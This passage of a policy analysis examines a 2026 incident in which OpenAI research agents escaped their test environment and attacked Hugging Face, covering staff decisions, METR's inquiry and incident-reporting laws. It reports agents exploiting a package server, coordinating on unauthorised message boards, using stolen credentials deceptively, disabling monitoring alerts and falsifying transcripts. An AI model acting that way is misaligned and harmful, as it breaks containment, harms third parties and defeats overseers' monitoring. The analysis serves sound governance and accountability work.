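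OpenAI explained its agents' behaviour by examining what training had rewarded. It published no similar explanation of its staff's decisions, including what they would have lost by stopping the evaluation in June or delaying the restart in July.

The separate review might fill part of this gap. OpenAI says it covers the processes and working practices that shaped detection and response, which should include why leaders did not know about the message board. That scope does not necessarily include who wanted the evaluations running again on 7 July, or why. In mid-November, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported the steps that OpenAI said it had taken since the attack. These included technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising misbehaving agents, but no findings from the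 process review.

OpenAI at first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models resorting to bad strategies when tasks were hard. A broader analysis would also ask why the company tested such models in an environment that could not contain them.

### The employees who had warned executives

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a New York Times investigation, that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack. The employees were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The reporters, who viewed the messages, say the executives ignored the warnings.

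The emails are valuable evidence because the people who wrote them could not have known about the attack, so they wrote without hindsight bias. The emails also concerned monitoring, which was one of the things that failed. Harris's allegation against Microsoft, by contrast, depended heavily on what a former employee remembered after an attack. But executives at a large company receive many warnings, and most do not come true. It would help to know how many similar warnings OpenAI's executives received that year and how many they acted on.

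The evidence about why the executives ignored the emails is weaker. The Straits Times printed the article by Frenkel and colleagues under an AI-generated summary, which gives the need to meet release deadlines as the reason. The summary adds that independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, which the company at first dismissed, and that OpenAI now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. An AI-generated summary is a poor basis for a finding about motives. A reply from an executive telling employees that tests had to move quickly because of a release date would be much better evidence, and an investigator should ask for any such reply.

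### Whether release dates explain the decisions

The case meets some of the tests for an incentive explanation better than others. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are specific and dated. The emails show that executives had heard about the danger. But nobody has published a document from before the attack that connects either decision to a release date, and the on-call staff may not have known the release dates.

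The research model also complicates this explanation, because OpenAI did not plan to release it and so cannot have rushed its evaluation to meet a release date for that model. Release dates could still have mattered indirectly, since OpenAI tests models before releasing them and was running GPT-5.6 Sol on the same evaluation. Stopping ExploitGym or closing the package server would have delayed every team that used them. An investigator could check which teams were waiting for results on 5 July and whether any had a deadline.

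OpenAI's second response in July was much stricter than its first. After the outage on 4 July, staff removed a login that many research jobs shared, blocked the weaknesses they had found and let agents use the rebuilt server. On 20 July they stopped ExploitGym completely, temporarily cut off research jobs' outside connections, and blocked access to the package server, which they later removed altogether. OpenAI was therefore able to contain the agents quickly and much more strictly than it had after the outage, but doing so then would also have interrupted research.

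This shows that safety competed with research output, which is a condition for production pressure to matter, but it doesn't show that anyone felt pressure. On 5 July, staff knew only that agents had misused an internal server. By 20 July, they knew that the agents had broken into another company. Many careful people would have responded differently to these two situations even without a deadline.

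The decision to restart the evaluations had the clearest effect. The attack came from evaluation runs after 7 July, so it could not have happened that week if the evaluations had stayed off. Stopping the single run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack, because agents later got out through a different, previously unknown flaw. But a proper investigation of the message board in June might have persuaded the leaders to keep the evaluations off in July.

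Investigators could also test the deadline explanation against OpenAI's records. If release dates influenced on-call staff, those staff should have stopped evaluations less often in the weeks before a release than after similarly serious alerts at other times. If they almost never stopped an evaluation at any time of year, the better explanation would be that nobody expected them to.

### An AcciMap of the attack

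The AcciMap below is this report's own, not one from OpenAI or any other investigator. Because it is a table, its third column replaces the lines that an AcciMap normally draws between linked factors. Rasmussen's levels have no obvious place for an AI agent, so agents share a level with people here.

| Level | Factor | What it may have led to | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | Any duty to have the test environment checked from outside | Better or worse containment | An open question |
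| Company planning | Release dates | Executives ignored warnings about monitoring | Weak: an AI-generated summary of a news article |
| Company planning | Monitoring of agents' reasoning that concentrated on internal coding | Nobody noticed the agents' plans | Fair: a later monitor would have caught them, but OpenAI developed it with hindsight |
| Company planning | Testing without the usual safeguards | Agents attacked infrastructure more readily | Good: in OpenAI's later experiments, ChatGPT's usual setup could cut this tendency more than 100-fold |
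| People's and agents' actions | Advice on 27 June not to stop the run | Leaders still did not know about the message board on 5 July | Fair: the dates fit, but OpenAI gives no reason |
| People's and agents' actions | Restart on 7 July | Agents got back online and attacked Hugging Face | Strong: OpenAI's dated records |
| People's and agents' actions | Probing that training had rewarded | Agents looked for a way out | Fair: probing increased during training |
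| Equipment and surroundings | Tasks that no model had solved | Agents looked for answers elsewhere | Good: 93 percent of the tasks they discussed |
| Equipment and surroundings | Flaws in the package server | Agents reached the internet | Strong: technical records |

The evidence is strongest near the bottom of the table and weakest near the top, where incentives usually appear, because of which records OpenAI has published. The company kept logs of its agents' actions and could search their written reasoning, but outsiders have seen almost nothing of what its managers wrote to each other. Another analyst might also draw the links differently, as the tests of AcciMap showed.

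The row on monitoring matters to an investigator because it records a choice about resources. OpenAI already had software that read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly to watch models that its own staff used for coding. The company claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, an investigator could ask what resources it would have taken to extend the monitoring earlier, and whether the two employees' emails had proposed doing so.

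### When several companies fail in the same way

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches in 2026, some of them in tests run by the contractor Irregular. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that California had singled the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

Several companies might have similar failures because they share a supplier, a technical change or an incentive. The supplier is the easiest to check. If Irregular's methods were at fault, breaches should be much more common in the tests it ran than in comparable tests that the developers ran themselves. A shared supplier is a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack, though, because that attack began in an environment that OpenAI had built.

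Improvements in agents' abilities probably explain much of the timing. Agents can now work for long periods, find unknown flaws and share what they learn, so a test environment that contained an older model may not contain a newer one. OpenAI says it chose its controls to balance security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Other developers may have had the same outdated understanding.

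The tests were meant to measure whether models could break into systems, so the companies had more reason than anyone to expect that a model might break out of its own environment. Competition could explain why containment fell behind. A developer that stopped to rebuild its test environment would learn less about its models and release them later, while its rivals carried on. Every developer would then have a reason to wait until something went wrong.

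Recurrence alone doesn't favour the incentive over the technical change as an explanation, because both affected the whole industry at about the same time. The Cyber Safety Review Board could compare Microsoft with rivals that had better protections. An investigator would need a similar comparison here, such as a developer that tested equally capable models without a breach. Competition would be a more convincing explanation if that developer had isolated its tests more strictly and released its models later. If it had been as rushed, something other than a slower pace must have protected it.

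It would also help to compare one company's tests of models meant for release with its tests of models used only for research. If the models were similar but the release tests had weaker isolation, deadlines would be a likely reason. At OpenAI, the main attacker was a research model, which is mild evidence against that explanation.

### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. To prevent another attack, it plans to isolate research systems more strongly, monitor agents' reasoning more widely, improve training, and set a clearer procedure for responding to incidents. None of these measures addresses release dates or what staff gain by keeping a test running.

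One new rule does change what happens when staff are unsure. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour, and responders can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue, whereas at NASA and Davis-Besse it fell on the person raising a concern. If staff had followed this rule on 27 June, the evaluation would probably have stopped.

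The rule depends on reliable alerts. OpenAI tested its new monitor on an attack it already understood, after improving the monitor's ability to find that type of behaviour, so the monitor might miss a different attack. According to California's lawsuit, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. For this reason, OpenAI plans to use several independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

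OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. It has not said whether those people will be independent of the teams waiting for results. The *Columbia* investigators wanted the same independence at NASA, and it would matter most for a decision like the one on 7 July.

For the investigation, OpenAI let two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine records of the agents' behaviour. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

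OpenAI is also checking what else its agents have done. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, a Vietnamese news report, says that the company is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expects this to take months. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, but stresses that a notice does not necessarily mean agents broke in. It has acknowledged that its agents accessed an Australian health statistics portal and websites belonging to US federal agencies. The review could show how often agents went further than their tasks required, which would be a better test of whether such behaviour is "rare" than a single case.

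### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his complaint that he received no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

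OpenAI gave a different explanation, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter they had written to its safety leaders, and still intended to bring in outside evaluators.

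Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not described what the researchers did. A company can run blameless reviews and still dismiss someone who leaks confidential information. Either way, the dismissals may affect later investigations. An employee who knows something awkward about the decisions in June or July now has to consider whether telling an outside investigator could get them fired. The researchers wrote in their letter that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI could reduce this fear by stating clearly what staff may tell an approved evaluator.

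The dismissals also bear on the main technical remedy, which is monitoring agents' reasoning. Korbak said he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes this was the real reason for his dismissal. Whether or not he is right about that, his concern is relevant because much of OpenAI's plan relies on reading that reasoning.

### Outside inquiries and California's lawsuit

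Governments have asked for more information than OpenAI has published. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. There are also inquiries in the US Senate and in Australia. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November.

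Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and that it broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it takes the problem seriously, has investigated it openly and has dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

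The attack could have been "predictable" in one respect and "unexpected" in another. After the events of May and June, OpenAI's staff could have predicted that agents would try to get out again, but they could hardly have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack a particular company. OpenAI's own timeline gives the state a good case on the first point. To show that a preference for growth was the reason, the state will need evidence about why people made their decisions.

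The state may not have that evidence yet. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Communications with outsiders are unlikely to record why staff restarted an evaluation. If the case continues, the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal messages. Investigators learned what Boeing's employees thought about pilot training from messages of that kind.

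The remedies California wants would affect incentives differently. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly influence a company of OpenAI's size. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. That could make unsafe testing much less attractive, but the state would have to show which profits came from the misconduct, and the main attacker was a model that OpenAI never sold.

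## Who may investigate an AI developer, and what they may see

California had to subpoena OpenAI and then sue it to see the company's internal messages. Evidence of incentives is mostly in emails, pay plans and schedules. An investigator who can't read those may describe a failure in great detail and still be unable to explain why managers took the risk. American crash investigators have had much better access for decades, so their access is a useful benchmark for AI investigations.

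### How the NTSB gets its evidence

The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a court can enforce the subpoena. The agency makes recommendations but regulates nobody, so it could criticise the FAA over Boeing's door plug without judging its own work. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that the first American body for investigating air crashes dates from the 1920s, and that the present one emerged only in the 1970s, after significant battles over its membership, size and independence.

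The NTSB also relies on the companies it investigates. It makes the manufacturer, the airline and others with technical knowledge "parties" to the investigation. Their engineers help gather the facts, and each party may propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis. Companies cannot send lawyers or insurers as their representatives. The system gives the NTSB expertise it could not afford to employ, though some of the experts work for a company that may be at fault.

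Under section 1154 of title 49 of the US Code, nobody may use the NTSB's report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages. A company therefore risks less by cooperating with the NTSB. The rule protects the NTSB's conclusions but not the facts behind them, so a victim's family can still demand that the manufacturer hand over the emails it gave the NTSB, and can show them to a jury.

An investigator with access to a company's records may still make no finding about incentives. The NTSB could have demanded Uber's targets and pay plans after the crash in Tempe, but its report hardly discusses what Uber rewarded.

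### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had no power to compel evidence when it and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

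OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they hide their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. Everything else was out of scope, including management decisions, OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The period included the 27 June advice not to stop the test and the 7 July decision to resume testing, but none of the seven questions covered the staff's reasons for either.

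The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth to nine researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

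METR acknowledges weaknesses in its analysis. Three people could not read all the material, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, analyse most of it. Sol made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis.

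METR also discloses its own incentive to maintain good relationships with AI companies, which its work depends on. The investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR acknowledges that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about this, because a manufacturer can't refuse the next investigation.

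Critics argued that METR should have refused these terms. They thought OpenAI had withheld the most important records, on how the agents began to cooperate, and that METR should have demanded them or publicly withdrawn. METR had some bargaining power because OpenAI had already announced the assessment. The criticism is partly unfair, since METR traced the main message board to a single agent on 8 July and never claimed to have found the root cause. But researchers told METR that these models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, and the agreed period was too short to show how this began.

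In the report, METR called the investigation "an excellent precedent" for independent inquiries of this kind. OpenAI's conduct offers some evidence for this. It first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200, some of which were also in the first set. A company that wanted only a quick endorsement could have stopped after the first visit. However, the precedent is for studying a company's agents, and the terms would not help an outsider who wanted to read its managers' emails.

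### What METR wants next time

In late July METR had made a more ambitious proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers would keep a systematic log of incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst ones thoroughly. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so a narrower one might establish the basic facts first.

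OpenAI gave METR only part of the access that the proposal calls for.

| Access METR wants | What it had in August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main attacker |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers, mainly about the agents and the data |
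| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |

METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. This would be unusually good evidence, because an AI developer willing to pay for the computing can retrain a model without a suspected reward, whereas the payroll investigators can't rerun the head of product's decision without her bonus.

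The root causes METR has in mind are in the model's training. By interviewing staff, an investigator could also learn who chose the training tasks and whether a deadline limited the checks on them. But the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, does not call for emails, schedules or pay plans, so an investigator would have little to check the staff's answers against.

### What developers must report

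Laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to send a report rather than let someone investigate. The table covers the main European and American rules, including one that is still a bill.

| Rule | Deadline | Causes the developer must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, once its rules for high-risk systems apply | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The likely cause, then root causes in a final report | National regulators |
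| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which developers sign voluntarily | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Root causes of the model's behaviour, including failed safeguards | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None, only a short description of the incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
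| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | None, only a short description of the incident | An office within the state's financial regulator |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 72 hours | None, though later regulations could add them | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |

None of these rules specifically requires developers to report organisational causes. A developer could report under any of them that a release date had cut its testing short, but it would have little reason to volunteer this.

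Some serious incidents may not be reportable at all. According to Sidhu and colleagues, losing control of a model counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury, and New York has adopted the same definition. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not count on that basis. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. METR found that agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts, but whether that met both conditions could be disputed at length.

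The FRONTIER Act would drop the requirement for an injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day in July, would require incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but would exempt those that occur during structured testing. The attack that prompted the bill began during such a test (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

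Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who received a report could not subpoena anyone or demand documents. The largest developers, probably about five companies, would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. That organisation's staff might learn much more than the official, but they would be assessing their own client. To address this risk, the bill would require GAO to report every year on whether these organisations were still independent.

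The bill, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, may change considerably. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it would replace the safety laws for frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). In November, Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that her version would also expand incident reporting, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

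### Proposals for an investigation board

Two newer bills would create an investigator. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes Senator Edward Markey's September 2026 proposal for an independent five-member board with subpoena power. The board would publish its findings, and Markey wants it to investigate organisational as well as technical factors. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, critics of the present arrangement argue that AI companies have too much control over investigations of their own breaches.

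Markey's board comes closest to the NTSB, but it would investigate only cybersecurity incidents. It could examine an AI agent's attack on a federal agency or a power company, and perhaps the one on Hugging Face, but not the OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter users, because that update breached no one's systems.

In November a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the act would set up a board within CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to identify the root causes of major incidents. The board would have no enforcement power and would not assign legal liability. Its place within CISA is a disadvantage because CISA helps respond to major breaches, so the board might have to judge its parent agency's work.

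The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Microsoft, had no subpoena power, and no law protected it from closure. A board created by Congress would be harder to close. The case for subpoena power is especially strong when a board investigates incentives. In 2024, Trey Herr told senators that a subpoena was a basic and useful tool when a company might have a profit motive to protect information (The Washington Times, 2024).

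Congressional committees already have subpoena power. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised. The House committee that investigated Boeing obtained contracts and internal messages that explained a great deal about the 737 MAX. But only one party's staff wrote the committee's report, and politicians choose what to investigate partly for political reasons. A new cross-party group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly. A caucus can't subpoena anyone, so it will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government.

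Insurers might also investigate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim over an AI agent. The company making the claim would have a strong reason to cooperate because it wants to be paid, and the insurer would want to know whether a similar incident was likely. However, the public might never see the report.

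### Whether protection makes companies more candid

Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, thinks policy should mainly aim for rapid disclosure. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes him as fearing that companies will conceal vulnerabilities if a report automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. OpenAI's experience gives other developers some reason to worry, since its disclosures led to several inquiries and California's lawsuit. But staying silent was also risky, because Hugging Face had announced the breach and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

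If prompt reporting always brought immunity, a manager could rush a release, report the resulting failure within 72 hours and keep the bonus. Chris Parker, Laseter's colleague, suggests product recalls as a guide. Companies sometimes discover defects that customers and regulators can't see, so they need incentives to disclose and correct them, and credible consequences if they don't.

Aviation treats near misses and crashes differently. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, people who promptly report a near miss almost always escape discipline, while the NTSB can compel evidence after a crash. Trout and colleagues want a similar division for AI, with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for other reports. Markey's bill includes anonymised reporting of near misses, and Ross's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* proposes a voluntary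 federal programme for reporting flaws in AI systems.

Anonymous reports would probably be more useful for finding technical faults than for finding incentives. They could show that developers often skip a particular test just before a release, but it would be hard to report that an executive's bonus depended on the release date without revealing the company.

Compulsory reporting gives developers an incentive to reduce the number of incidents they have to report. A developer that had to report every escape from a test environment could train its models not to try, but it could also end up, perhaps without meaning to, with models that try only when nobody is watching. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the two outcomes would look the same from outside, because both would produce fewer reports.

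Legal privilege limits what investigators can obtain, even with a subpoena. In the United States, it protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and a related rule protects much of what a company prepares for a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. A manager's email about a release date does not become privileged just because the company later sends it to its lawyers. But privilege may cover a post-mortem that the lawyers commission, and their notes from interviewing the manager about the email.

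A company that expects to be sued has a reason to let lawyers run its investigation, because legal privilege can keep the findings confidential. Cruise did this but chose to publish the result, while Microsoft cited privilege when the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about its inaccurate post. An outside investigator can avoid much of this problem by asking for ordinary business records from before the failure, which are also free of hindsight bias because they were written before anyone knew the outcome.

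Employees often tell investigators which records to ask for. A whistleblower gave Congress the survey in which Boeing's certification staff reported undue pressure. People also notice things that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

The FRONTIER Act would let anyone, including a developer's employees, report an incident confidentially, but it would not protect employees from being fired for doing so. The draft it grew from protected whistleblowers across the industry and gave employees rights they could not sign away. A separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, but according to Broadband Breakfast, the committee had still not met to amend and vote on it by late November 2026.

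California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to METR, so an OpenAI employee who wanted to tell METR why managers had restarted the tests on 7 July would need the company's permission or the protection of another law.
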